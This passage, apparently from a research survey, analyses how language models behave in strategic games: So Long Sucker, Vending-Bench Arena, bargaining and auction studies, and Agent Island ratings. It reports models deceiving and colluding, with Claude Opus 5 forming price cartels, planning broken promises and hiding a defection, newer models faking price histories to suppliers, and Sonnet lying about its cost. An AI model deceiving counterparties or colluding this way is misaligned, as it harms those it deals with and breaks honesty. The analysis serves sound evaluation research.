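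Another count, of 237 "gaslighting phrases", is even weaker. It adds up Gemini's uses of four expressions: "look at the board" (89 times), "obviously" (67), "as promised" (45) and "you're hallucinating" (36). An honest player could use any of them. In the developer's main example, Gemini mocked Yellow for claiming captures that Gemini said hadn't happened. This is gaslighting only if the captures did happen, which a reader would have to check against the board.

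#### What people found when they played

The developer put the game online, and people who tried it reported serious faults. Some got stuck when the software asked them to donate a chip. One found that illegal moves by a Llama model made chips vanish, which confused the models counting them. Others saw models congratulate one another on captures that had not happened. One person could win by capturing whenever a pile contained an opponent's chip and otherwise playing on the largest pile.

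The developer replied that the online version used cheaper models than the research games, promised to look into one of the errors, and added more Gemini models. Others complained that a language model seemed to have written much of the article. The developer admitted using one for the page's text, but said a person had reviewed the analysis of phrases and the game data came from a program. The code and logs are public.

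That reply explains why the opponents were weak, but it doesn't show that the research games were free of the software faults. If a chip disappears by mistake, two honest players can give different accounts of the board, and one may accuse the other of hallucinating. Anyone reusing the logs should first replay the moves to check that the software applied the rules correctly.

#### Three models against one person

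Between 19 January and 19 February 2026, people completed 605 online games, each against three models, and won 535 of them, or 88.4 per cent. That left about 12 per cent for the three models to share, or about 4 per cent each. Gemini won 3.7 per cent of its games with a person, which is what we would expect if the people were simply much better at the game. The second article contrasts this figure with Gemini's 70 per cent win rate against other models, and concludes instead that its deceptions work on models but not on people.

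The human win rate may also be somewhat too high, because only about a tenth of the sessions ended in a completed game and some people may have left when they were falling behind. The developer checked 2,900 games that people had abandoned after at least one turn, and found that the person had already been eliminated in only 20. But nobody had been eliminated in 98 per cent of the abandoned games, so this check doesn't rule out that people left because they were falling behind.

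These games are more informative about coalitions against a strong player. The three models don't seem to have united against the person, the likely winner, although they had good reason to and about 92 per cent of their private notes mentioned the person. When a model removed a chip from a captured pile, it chose another model's chip 86 per cent of the time and the person's only 14 per cent. Each model had two models and one person as opponents, so if it had treated them equally, a third of those chips would have been the person's. The choice also depended on which chips were in the piles, and a careful person may have left few of their own exposed.

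The developer also suggests that teams of different models are harder to beat than three copies of one model. The main evidence is that people won 60 per cent of their games against one mixed team, but that team played only five games. Another mixed team lost 87.6 per cent of its 226 games, about the same as three copies of Gemini 3 Flash, which lost 88 per cent of 25 games.

### Price agreements between vending machines

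In Vending-Bench Arena, Andon Labs had three models run vending machines on the same street. Players can sell goods to one another, so the game has transfers, but it has no takeovers, and players can stay in business without eliminating anyone. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), each model's task was to make more money than the others.

The business magazine Inc. Russia gives more detail on the price agreement that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed in July 2026 and then undercut by one cent. The drinks cost the sellers $1.50 a bottle. When Sol lowered its price to $2.14, Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and Opus matched the new price the next day. Sol then asked the management to punish Opus for breaking the agreement, although Sol had broken it first.

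Whether breaking an agreement is profitable depends on how the others respond. Suppose three sellers each charge $2.15 a bottle and split sales of 90 bottles a day equally, and buyers always choose the cheapest machine.

| Prices | Daily profit of the seller that cut its price first |
|---|---|
| All three charge $2.15 | 30 × $0.65 = $19.50 |
| It charges $2.14 and the others $2.15 | 90 × $0.64 = $57.60 |
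| All three charge $2.14 | 30 × $0.64 = $19.20 |
| All three charge $1.60 | 30 × $0.10 = $3.00 |

The price cut brings in an extra $38.10 on the first day. If the rivals only match it, as Opus did, the seller then loses 30 cents a day, and the first day's gain lasts about four months. If they punish the seller by cutting to $1.60, the seller loses $16.50 a day, and the gain is gone by the third day. A model that expects its rivals to match its price but not to punish it has little reason to keep the agreement. If its task is to finish ahead of them, it may accept lower profits as long as theirs fall further.

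Opus proposed or joined price cartels in all six runs of the July test. Inc. Russia reports that Opus planned to break some of its cartel promises when it made them, by cutting the prices of its most profitable products. Opus also suggested dividing the market by type of product. It started a wholesale business and offered rivals discounts if they kept to retail prices that suited it, threatening a price war if they refused. A rival that left this coalition would lose its discount, so discounts as well as promises held the coalition together.

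TechFeed, a Japanese news aggregator, describes a more harmful break in which Opus abandoned an agreement with Kimi K3 and didn't tell it for a week, during which both competitors undercut Kimi. According to TechRepublic, Opus also recognised at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, an American competition law, but it later made similar proposals.

Opus broke 11 agreements, far more than its two rivals combined, yet Sol won. Opus might have earned even less by keeping its agreements. The record balance of $11,182 that TechRepublic attributes to the competition is Opus's average from running a machine without rivals, according to the leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*.

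According to Inc. Russia, Andon Labs' researchers warned that the test yields individual observations rather than a sound basis for comparing how trustworthy the models are. They also acknowledged that the models knew they were in a simulation. There were only six runs, and the agreements within a run aren't independent. If two sellers make and break a truce every few weeks, that one relationship can produce most of the 11 breaks. A comparison should therefore report the results run by run.

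#### Other models in the same game

Newer models haven't been consistently more or less likely to form cartels than older ones. In May 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 took part in price cartels less than earlier models but also made less money. Less than two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described Claude Fable 5 as a step back towards the deceptive behaviour of those earlier models.

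In September, three newer models played four games and did not collude. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports average final balances of $10,530 for GPT-6 Sol, $8,094 for Claude Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games, so a model could do well without a cartel. But a cartel needs at least two willing members, and Andon Labs had replaced all three players at once, so a model that would have joined a cartel in July might have found no partner in September.

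The three models still deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misrepresented terms it had already agreed to, while GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. Because the models made no pacts with one another, a measure that covered only promises between players would have missed all of this.

### Which betrayals could the players have avoided?

The rules of So Long Sucker force every winner to turn on its last ally, so doing so reveals little about a model. Its earlier promises are more informative. The same is true near the end of the Elimination Game, where a player may have to vote against a former partner but doesn't have to promise two partners the same place in the final.

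| Situation | What the rules force the player to do | What it could do without breaking a promise |
|---|---|---|
| Two allies left in So Long Sucker | Outlast the other | Promise help only until the third player is out |
| Three players left in the Elimination Game | Vote against one of the others | Promise a place in the final to only one of them |
| A price agreement in Vending-Bench Arena | Nothing | Refuse to join, or announce that it is leaving |
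| East's pact with South in the opening scene | Nothing | Leave South's 25 coins alone |

Opus's week of silence towards Kimi was one of the avoidable betrayals. Opus could have left the agreement openly and then cut its prices. It would have lost the advantage of surprise, but it would not have gone out of business.

Researchers could measure a player's temptation to break a promise as *b* − *h*, where *b* is the best result it could expect from breaking the promise and *h* is the best it could expect from keeping it. In the opening scene, East's temptation was 25 coins if that was the last turn and players kept their earnings. In a game with a single winner, *b* and *h* would be chances of winning. Researchers could estimate them by saving the game just before the decision and replaying it many times, with the player keeping its promise in half the replays and breaking it in the other half.

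They could then compare models at the same level of temptation. A model that betrays an ally to gain one coin is less trustworthy than one that does so only when it would otherwise lose the game, even if both break the same number of promises. The method would also separate betrayals that come from malice or carelessness from those that are good play. If *b* is lower than *h*, breaking the promise leaves both the traitor and the ally worse off, so the instruction to win can't justify it.

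Whether a betrayal was necessary depends on the moves remaining as well as the scoring rule. Before East attacked South, East had 55 coins, North had 45 and South had 25. If the game had ended there and the richest player had taken the whole prize, East would have won without attacking. East had a reason to attack only if another move remained, because South could then have paid North 11 coins, giving North 56 and the win.

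## When does a stronger model take more from weaker ones?

A player can take more than its share without breaking a promise, by getting better terms in deals that everybody keeps. In several bargaining games, more capable models have helped create more value and also kept a larger part of it. But two copies of the same model can divide a surplus just as unequally, so a lopsided deal doesn't prove that one player was stronger.

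### What counts as taking too much?

*Extraction* is the amount a player receives above a stated fair benchmark. The choice of benchmark can change the verdict.

Suppose North starts with goods worth 40 coins, and East and South with goods worth 10 each. North can create a surplus of 30 by trading with East and another 30 by trading with South. East and South have nothing to offer each other. After both trades, North has goods worth 66 coins, and East and South have goods worth 27 each.

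| Benchmark | North's fair amount | North's extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split of everything | 40 | 26 |
| Equal gains from trade | 60 | 6 |
| Shapley value | 70 | −4 |

An equal split ignores what the players brought to the game. An equal-gains split gives each player its starting goods plus a third of the 60 coins of surplus. The Shapley value, a player's average contribution, gives North half the surplus from each trade, because neither trade can happen without North. North took slightly less than this. None of the three benchmarks is correct for every game, so researchers should choose one before they see the results.

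Where players divide goods and can't pay each other, another common benchmark is the Nash bargaining solution. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) explains that this is the outcome that maximises the product of the players' gains over what they would have without a deal. Suppose North and East are dividing a lamp, a chair and a desk, and get nothing if they disagree. North values the three at 60, 30 and 10, and East values them at 20, 30 and 50. If North takes only the lamp, North gets 60 and East gets 80, and the product is 4,800. If North also takes the chair, they get 90 and 50, so the total is still 140 but the product falls to 4,500. By this benchmark, North extracts 30 points by taking the chair.

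### Larger surpluses and larger shares

Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran more than 5,000 games with over 30 models to see how differences in capability affect bargaining (*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, ICML 2026 workshops). The models divided items, negotiated treaties or decided together how to spend a budget.

Zhang and colleagues varied the players' capability, their number and the degree of competition between them. They measured capability by each model's rating on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 100 points means voters prefer the higher-rated model about 64 per cent of the time. They separately varied the reasoning budget, the number of tokens a model may use to think before it acts. Competition is the extent to which one player can gain only if another loses. In the furniture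 example, giving East the same values as North would increase competition, because both would want the lamp most and their total would be 100 however they divided the items.

More capable models raised joint efficiency and also extracted more from weaker opponents. Zhang and colleagues place the shift from fair to exploitative play among the most capable models already in use. They conclude that choosing a more capable model doesn't guarantee a *Pareto improvement*, a change that benefits somebody and harms nobody.

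A stronger partner can create more value and take a larger share of it in the same deal. Suppose East and an equally capable partner create 80 coins and keep 40 each. With a stronger partner, they create 100. If the stronger partner takes 55, it extracts five coins more than an equal split would give it, but East still gets 45, five more than with the equally capable partner. If the stronger partner takes 65, East gets only 35 and would have done better with the equally capable one. Extraction therefore doesn't always harm the weaker player, and readers can't distinguish these cases if a study reports only the stronger player's share.

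The experiment is impressively large, but it supports a general trend better than a verdict on any two models. Thirty models form 435 pairs, or 1,305 combinations of pair and game across the three games. If Zhang and colleagues had spread 5,000 games evenly over these combinations, each pair would have played each game fewer than four times, even before varying the competition or the number of players.

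The effect of capability is also hard to isolate. A higher-rated model is usually newer, and its developer may have trained it differently, so it could take more because it bargains more aggressively rather than because it is more capable. Varying the reasoning budget is a cleaner comparison because it changes one thing about the same model. Zhang and colleagues found that more reasoning did not reliably improve a model's bargaining results.

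#### Where the versions differ

The conference published two versions of the abstract of *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*. Both contain the findings above, but only the version that names the authors gives the largest number of players (ten). Only the other includes the finding that the effect of capability becomes non-monotone when competition is high, meaning that a more capable model sometimes does worse than a less capable one. One possible reason is that strong models hold out for more when there is little to gain together, and then fail to agree.

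A Princeton senior thesis from April, also called *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), describes the fair benchmarks. It uses the Nash bargaining solution for item allocation and for "diplomatic accords", apparently the treaty game under another name. For the budgeting game it uses Lindahl cost sharing, in which players pay for a shared project in proportion to what it is worth to them. If a project costs 60 coins and is worth 60 to North, 30 to East and 10 to South, they pay 36, 18 and 6. If each paid 20 instead, South would pay twice what the project is worth to it.

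The thesis and the workshop paper seem to disagree about treaties. In the thesis, signs of exploitation were strongest in item allocation and diplomatic accords, while the main difficulty in the budgeting game was coordination when money was scarce. According to both workshop abstracts, treaty bargaining absorbs capability gaps more stably than the other two games. The models or the rules may have changed between April and the workshops. The two findings are also compatible if "stably" means that the amount a stronger player takes changes little as the capability gap grows. For example, exploitation would be high but stable if the stronger player took ten extra points whether it led by 50 rating points or 200.

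If treaties do protect weaker players, it may be because a treaty covers several issues at once. A player that concedes too much on one issue can ask for something on another, and can refuse to sign if the whole package is bad. In item allocation, a player that has given away the only item it wanted has less to bargain with. Researchers could test this explanation by having players settle the treaty one issue at a time, with no later changes. If the protection comes from negotiating the issues together, stronger models should then take more from weaker ones.

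The thesis also includes preliminary games with more than two players, in which more capable models kept their advantage and sometimes increased it. It attributes this to coalitions and to focal points, which are outcomes that players settle on because they stand out. A strong model might benefit from proposing the first clear plan, because the plan becomes a focal point, even if the model persuades no one that it is fair.

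### Does other evidence support the trend?

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* gives clearer evidence that stronger models reach more efficient deals than that they take a larger share. Across nine models bargaining over supply contracts, average efficiency rose from 91.0 per cent in the lowest tier of models to 96.4 in the middle and 98.9 at the top. The division of the surplus depended on which company made the model and how patient the players were, meaning how little value they lost by waiting, rather than on tier. Extra reasoning made no significant difference to the buyer's share. Most of the lost efficiency came from sensible deals with poor terms.

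In three bargaining games in *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025), some of the leading models consistently beat weaker ones, although the leading models also kept biases that an opponent could exploit. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) found that a model's size did not reliably predict its payoff in five games. For example, in a game where two firms choose how much to produce, Llama models competed aggressively, while most Granite and Mistral models cooperated. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because size and LMArena ratings are different measures.

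*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models in single-round dilemmas, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The models consistently defected, with or without reasoning. This suggests that models don't need long reasoning to put their own payoff first, which fits the weak effect of reasoning budgets in the bargaining studies.

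The best evidence about a capability gap comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a market in which Claude models bought and sold real belongings on behalf of the company's employees. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* describes four parallel markets. Claude Opus 4.5 represented everybody in two of them, and in the other two each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. People with the stronger model got objectively better outcomes. Because the models were assigned at random, differences in the people or their belongings are unlikely to explain this. But the better outcomes don't necessarily reflect extraction, meaning getting more out of the other side, because a good negotiator can also do better by finding more suitable trades.

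### Unequal deals between equal players

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) varied what the players knew about one another. It tested ten models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, at low reasoning effort. The models traded resources, bargained over the price of a single item or took part in an auction with several buyers and sellers. In the main experiments, each model played against copies of itself, so the players were equally capable.

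| What players learn about the others | Trade | Bargaining | Auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least | Nothing about their values | Nothing about the other's value or cost | Nothing about their values or costs |
| Coarse | Which resources the other prefers | That a profitable price exists | The order of buyers by value and sellers by cost |
| Full | What each unit is worth to the other | The other's exact value or cost | Everyone's exact value or cost |

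#### How exact values help a player demand more

In the main trading game, each player has plenty of the resource that the other wants. For example, North might have two units of X and one of Y, while East has one of X and two of Y. North values Y at 80 a unit and X at 20, while East values X at 80 and Y at 20.

| Trade | North's gain | East's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One X for one Y | 60 | 60 | 120 |
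| Two X for two Y | 120 | 120 | 240 |
| One X for two Y | 140 | 40 | 180 |

If East has offered two units of Y for two of X, North can gain another 20 by asking for two units of Y in return for one of X. East then gets 80 less than under its own offer but still does better than with no trade. Erdogan and colleagues use the term "extractive counteroffer" for this kind of move, which raises the proposer's gain but lowers the total.

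With coarse information, North knows that East prefers X to Y but not by how much. If East valued X at 55 and Y at 45, East would lose 35 from the unequal trade and should refuse it. With full information, North can check that East will still gain, so it can demand more with less risk of refusal.

Some models became more demanding when they had full information. In the 30 markets where the second player had more room to extract, GPT-6 Sol made 0.63 extractive counteroffers per negotiation with coarse information and 1.50 with full information. The second player's gain rose by 11.1 per cent of the largest possible total, and the first player's fell by 22.5 per cent. Over all 90 markets, GPT-6 Sol's efficiency dropped from 97.7 to 90.8 per cent.

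Claude Sonnet 5 used the same information to find better trades, which raised its efficiency from 72.1 to 85.6 per cent and benefited both sides. In a harder version with ten resources, nine of the ten models did better with full information than with coarse information, probably because good trades were harder to find from rankings alone. A model that already does well with rankings may use exact values mainly to ask for more.

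#### Moving first

In single-item bargaining, a model could take nearly the whole surplus from a copy of itself. With a limit of two messages, the first player makes the only offer and the second accepts or rejects it. GPT-5.1 as seller got 97.3 per cent of the surplus in completed deals when it moved first and knew the buyer's exact value. When the buyer moved first with the same information, the seller got 0.4 per cent. With a limit of six messages, the seller got 74.5 per cent when it moved first and 32.6 per cent when the buyer did.

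A study of unequal models would therefore have to let each model move first equally often. Even then, a strong model might make better use of the first move than a weak one.

Agreements can also become less fair as they become more frequent. With four messages, full information raised GPT-5.1's rate of agreement from 70 to 93.3 per cent. Erdogan and colleagues scored the balance of each deal as 4*s*(1 − *s*), where *s* is one side's share of the surplus, so an equal division scores one. The average score of GPT-5.1's agreements fell from 0.84, the score of a 70–30 division, to 0.24, about the score of a 94–6 division.

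#### When both sides ask for too much

The auction has three buyers and three sellers, who each submit one final price without talking. The software pairs the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest. If a pair's bid is at least as high as its asking price, the pair trades at the price halfway between the two.

Efficiency was lower with full information than with coarse information for nine of the ten models, all except Gemini 3.7 Flash. It fell from 94.6 to 64.1 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 97.4 to 62.1 per cent for Grok 4.7, but by only 1.6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5.

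Erdogan and colleagues propose an explanation: knowing the exact values encourages each side to demand more of the surplus. Suppose an item costs the seller 20 coins and is worth 60 to the buyer. With coarse information, the seller might ask for 30 and the buyer bid 50, so they trade at 40 and gain 20 each. With full information, each may try to get three-quarters of the 40-coin surplus. The seller then asks for 50, the buyer bids 30, and they don't trade.

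The data fit this explanation well. With full information, every model asked for more above cost as a seller, and every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash bid further below what the item was worth to it as a buyer. The software still paired suitable buyers and sellers, and those pairs could have produced more than 99 per cent of the possible gains, so the losses came from buyers bidding less than sellers asked.

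In the two-player example, the trade would work at any price from 20 to 60 if both players submitted it, but neither can tell which price the other will choose. Each demand may have been reasonable if the model expected the other player to concede. They would have traded if both had followed a convention such as submitting the midpoint between cost and value.

A failed trade involves no extraction when measured by final payoffs, because nobody received anything. To study attempts to take more, researchers also need to look at the prices players asked for.

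Erdogan and colleagues also paired four of the models with one another. All six pairs did worse in the auction under full information, by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points, so the problem isn't limited to copies of one model. They averaged these results over both role assignments, so we can see how much each pair earned together but not which model took more.

### Exploitation, skill or mistakes?

Skill at the assigned task explains much of the extraction in these games. Erdogan and colleagues instructed the models to maximise their own gains. In the trading game, they added that "Counterpart utility matters only for predicting acceptance" and advised the models not to accept an offer merely because it was profitable. A model that demands more under these instructions is doing what it was told to do. The statistical agents in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*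 also made aggressive offers, although they had no concept of exploiting anyone.

When the weaker side makes a mistake, the stronger side's gain can look like skill. In one negotiation between two copies of Claude Sonnet 5, the seller's cost was 35 coins and the item was worth 41.4 to the buyer. The seller asked for 55. The buyer worked out that it would lose 13.6 coins and wrote that it should reject the offer, but accepted it anyway. The software blocked the deal, which would have given the seller 20 coins, more than three times the surplus of 6.4. The seller didn't know the buyer's value and had simply named a high price. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a loss 13 times in 270 negotiations, and never when it had full information.

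Similarly, Zhu and colleagues found that adding a structured procedure around the models helped weaker models far more than leading ones. If a procedure can close much of the gap, the weaker models were probably losing value through avoidable errors. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that models worked out their partner's preferences accurately and early but did not reliably get better deals as a result, so understanding the other side may not be the skill that weaker models lack.

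To exploit another player deliberately, a player must recognise that its gain depends on the other's mistake, weakness or false belief, and take the gain anyway. Gemini's "alliance bank" in So Long Sucker may be an example.

Erdogan and colleagues give an example of deception without gain. Claude Sonnet 5 was selling an item that cost it 22.4 coins, and GPT-5.1 offered 25. In its private reasoning, Sonnet calculated a profit of 2.6, but it told the buyer that 25 was below its cost. GPT-5.1 then reasoned that the cost was probably above 25 and raised its final offer to 26. Sonnet refused, giving up a profit of 3.6 coins, and both got nothing. Erdogan and colleagues caution that this one conversation doesn't establish an intention to deceive or prove that the false claim changed the outcome.

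Ordinary skill and the other side's mistakes are enough to explain the general trend in the scaling study. Showing that the stronger models exploited anyone deliberately would require evidence about what they believed, which their share of the surplus doesn't provide.

### Replacing the weaker player

A useful control replaces the weaker model with a program that follows a fixed strategy. Suppose a strong model takes 70 of 100 coins when it bargains with a weak one. The program is set to request 50 and accept any offer of at least 40. It makes no arithmetic errors, and its strategy doesn't change in response to persuasion.

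If the strong model now gets only 50, its earlier advantage probably came from the weak model's concessions. If it gets close to 60, the most the program allows, it has found the limit by bargaining well. A middling model should play the same program for comparison. If the middling model also gets 60, the strong model has no special skill in this setting.

Researchers could replace the stronger player in the same way, for example with a program that always demands 70 coins. If the program gets as much from the weak model as the strong model did, the weak model gives in to any firm demand. Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues found in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining* that a rigid "Tough" strategy exposed weaknesses in some models.

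Fixed opponents can also be hard to exploit. The hand-built agent in *Beating the Pool, Not the Game* (2026) played 117,280 games and did best in persuasion games, where other sellers often lied and buyers trusted too little. It did worst in negotiation, where many opponents were rule-based and rarely accepted counteroffers. Its results thus depended heavily on its opponents' mistakes.

To test for deliberate exploitation, the program could sometimes make an obvious slip, such as offering 80 coins for an item it has just said it values at 8. The strong model could accept, or ask whether the program meant 8. If it accepts without telling the other player about the slip, it has knowingly taken advantage if its private reasoning mentions the slip, but otherwise it may not have noticed. Researchers would also need to give some models permission to correct errors, since a model told only to maximise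 its payoff has a reason to stay silent.

### What a takeover would add

Neither the scaling study nor the disclosure study includes takeovers. A weak player that accepts a poor deal in those games gains less, but it keeps its assets and nobody can remove it. With takeovers, a stronger player can turn a small lead into control of everything its rival owns.

Suppose North has 50 coins and East has 30, and a player may take all of another player's coins if it has at least twice as many. North and East can make a series of deals that each create six coins, with five going to North and one to East.

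| Deals completed | North | East | Coins North needs for a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 30 | 60 |
| 1 | 55 | 31 | 62 |
| 2 | 60 | 32 | 64 |
| 3 | 65 | 33 | 66 |
| 4 | 70 | 34 | 68 |

North gets two coins more from each deal than it would from an equal split, or eight in all. After the fourth deal, it can take all 34 of East's coins. Every deal made East richer, so each would count as good for both players under a measure of gains from trade. If they had divided each surplus equally, North would never have reached the threshold.

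East could still protect itself before the fourth deal by insisting on two of the six coins. North would then have 69 coins and East 35, leaving North one coin short of a takeover. The second coin is worth far more to East than its face value because it prevents the takeover, and a fair benchmark for such a game would have to count that protection.

The threat of a takeover could also restrain a strong player, because weaker players have a reason to join forces before it reaches the threshold. Researchers could find out which effect is larger by comparing the same strong model's demands when one more coin would make a takeover possible and when it would not.

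## Can the models in one game be ranked fairly?

To show that strong models take more from weak ones, researchers must first know which models are strong. The scaling study of more than 30 models took its ratings from people's votes on LMArena. Most game benchmarks rank models by their results in the game. This works for large differences, such as GPT-5.5's lead over 48 other models in Agent Island. Further down the ranking, the order can depend on a model's opponents, its seat and luck.

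### From results to ratings

A model's *average payoff* is the total it earned divided by the number of games it played. Anyone can check it, and it distinguishes a narrow win from a large one. Under a winner-take-all rule, it is the share of games won. But it doesn't account for the strength of the opponents, so 40 coins a game against strong players may be a better result than 50 against weak ones.

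*TrueSkill*, which Microsoft developed to match players on its Xbox consoles, takes opponents into account. It gives each player an estimated skill, μ, and an uncertainty, σ. The method assumes that a player performs at its skill level plus or minus some random noise, and that players finish in order of performance. Finishing ahead of a highly rated player raises μ more than finishing ahead of a weak one, and σ shrinks as results accumulate. The chance that player 1 finishes ahead of player 2 is

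Φ[(μ₁ − μ₂) / √(2β² + σ₁² + σ₂²)],

where β is the size of the noise in a single game and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the number in brackets into a probability. With the usual β of 4.17 and a σ of 1 for both players, a lead of three points gives a 69 per cent chance of finishing ahead.

According to Ecosyste.ms, the Elimination Game leaderboard shows each model's μ with a bar of one σ on either side. Even if the bars of two equally uncertain models barely fail to overlap, the lower-rated model still has about an 8 per cent chance of being the better one.

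The *Plackett–Luce model*, named after the statistician Robin Plackett and the psychologist Duncan Luce, gives each player a positive weight, λ. In a game with *n* players,

P(*i* wins) = λᵢ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ).

If North, East and South have weights of 3, 2 and 1, they win 50, 33 and 17 per cent of their games. We find the probability of a complete finishing order by removing the winner and applying the formula again to the remaining players. North finishes first half the time, and East then beats South two times in three, so the order North, East, South has a probability of one in three.

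Under this formula, the odds between two players don't depend on who else is playing. North is one and a half times as likely to win as East whether they play with South or with five other models. This lets researchers compare models that have played different opponents, but the odds may depend on the other players in a game with alliances.

These methods ignore the margin of a win. Zhu and colleagues developed a related rating model for PieArena that works with payoffs of any size, so a language model that gets 90 of 100 coins rates higher than one that gets 51. It also gives confidence intervals. They consider their method more stable than Elo ratings, which change after every game and so depend on the order of the games.

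### The ranking in Agent Island

Agent Island, modelled on the television show *Survivor*, has neither payments nor takeovers. Seven different models play under random names. In each of five rounds, every player picks another to talk to privately, then makes a public pitch to stay in the game. The players vote in secret, and the one with the most votes is eliminated. All players, including the eliminated ones, then update their notes. After five rounds, the two remaining players make a last pitch, and the eliminated players choose the winner.

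In the sample game Murphy published, two players labelled XTFR and ZJLW agreed in the first round not to vote against each other. In the fifth round, XTFR voted against ZJLW. It then told the jury that the vote showed it put principles before alliances, and it lost the final to another player, PXBB.

Murphy ran 999 games with 49 models and estimated their skills with the Plackett–Luce model, using only the winner of each game. The win rates in the table are wins divided by games.

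| Rank | Model | Skill | 95% interval | Games | Wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.5 | 5.64 | 3.73–7.97 | 152 | 68 | 45% |
| 2 | GPT-5.2 | 3.10 | 2.07–4.57 | 249 | 77 | 31% |
| 3 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.86 | 1.84–4.21 | 246 | 69 | 28% |
| 5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.07 | 1.38–3.05 | 268 | 58 | 22% |
| 7 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 1.82 | 0.37–4.67 | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| 8 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.77 | 1.11–2.76 | 193 | 35 | 18% |
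| 10 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.64 | 1.07–2.37 | 274 | 52 | 19% |
| 20 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 0.89 | 0.02–3.35 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 21 | Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 0.84 | 0.49–1.34 | 281 | 28 | 10% |

These skills are plain weights, although some software reports Plackett–Luce skills as logarithms. GPT-5.5's skill of 5.64 and GPT-5.2's 3.10 give GPT-5.5 a 5.64 / (5.64 + 3.10) = 64.5 per cent chance of finishing ahead. If the skills were logarithms, the chance would be 92.7 per cent. Murphy's estimate is 64.4 per cent, which differs slightly because it averages over the whole range of plausible skills. The two models never played a two-player game against each other, so the figure means that when one of them wins a seven-player game, GPT-5.5 is the winner about 64 per cent of the time.

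The same score on this scale also means fewer expected wins against stronger opponents. GPT-5.5 should win 48 per cent of games against six players with a skill of 1, but only 23 per cent against six players as good as GPT-5.2.

#### How sure is the order?

Murphy's analysis gives a 99.8 per cent probability that GPT-5.5 is a better player than GPT-5.2, even though their intervals overlap. Two intervals can overlap when only their unlikely ends coincide. For GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the corresponding probability is only 66 per cent, so they can reasonably be treated as roughly tied.

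GPT-5.4 Pro has the strangest position. It lost its only game, but it ranks above Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, which won 28. The reason lies in the *prior*, the assumption about a model's skill before it has played. Murphy gives every model a prior with an average of 1 and updates it with each result. The estimate that comes out is roughly

λ ≈ (1 + wins) / (1 + sum of 1/*T* over the model's games),

where *T* is the total skill at the table, including the model's own. If *T* was 8 in GPT-5.4 Pro's one game, its skill is about 1 / (1 + 1/8) = 0.89. A single loss hardly moves the estimate, while hundreds of games had pulled Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview's below it.

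The formula also adjusts for the strength of opponents. When the players at a table are strong, *T* is large, so the game adds little to the denominator and a loss lowers a model's rating only slightly.

The interval for GPT-5.4 Pro runs from 0.02 to 3.35, which means almost nothing is known about the model. The ranks alone don't show this. Requiring a minimum number of games would solve the problem. So would ranking models by the lower end of their intervals, which would move GPT-5.2 Pro, seventh after five games, well below DeepSeek V4 Pro.

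Murphy points out that counting only winners makes skills slower to estimate. A game has seven possible winners but 5,040 possible finishing orders, so the full order gives much more information. But using it would change what the ranking measures. A player that takes risks to win may often be eliminated early, and a ranking by finishing order would penalise it even if those risks led to more wins.

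The ratings are also relative, because only the ratios between skills affect who wins. If every model improved equally at persuasion, no skill in the table would change. As Murphy notes, a new model can always beat the current leader, but a skill of 5.64 in one year's pool can't be compared directly with 5.64 in another's unless enough of the same models play in both.

### Jurors who favour their own company

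Murphy also checked whether models favour other models from the same company. In finals between models from two different companies, jurors from a finalist's own company were 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for it than other jurors were (95 per cent interval 4.7 to 11.8). Each of the 3,601 observations pairs one juror with one finalist, so they represent roughly half as many votes.

| Finalist's company | Extra support from its own models | Chance of a result this large if there were no preference |
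|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15.7 points | under 0.1% |
| Google | 10.4 points | 12.7% |
| xAI | 7.5 points | 12.4% |
| Anthropic | 3.7 points | 17.8% |

Only OpenAI's figure is clearly different from zero. For Google and xAI, the data are too thin to distinguish a sizeable preference from none.

Players had random names, so jurors couldn't tell from a finalist's name which company had made it. Models from one company may write alike and find the same arguments convincing. They may also have become allies earlier in the game because they agreed easily, in which case jurors are rewarding an alliance rather than similarity. Players do notice style, and in the sample game one accused two rivals of coordinating because their pitches used almost the same phrases.

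It doesn't matter much for the ranking which explanation is right. Suppose a neutral juror is equally likely to vote for North or the other finalist. If two of the five jurors come from North's company and each is 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for it, North's chance of winning rises from 50 to 56 per cent. If the increase is 15.7 points, the figure for OpenAI, North's chance rises to 62 per cent.

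A company with many models in the pool therefore has an advantage. OpenAI's models filled 21 per cent of the seats in the 999 games, compared with 7 per cent for DeepSeek's. A typical game with an OpenAI finalist would have included about one other OpenAI model. If that model is on the jury, the finalist's chance of winning an otherwise even final rises from 50 to 56 per cent.

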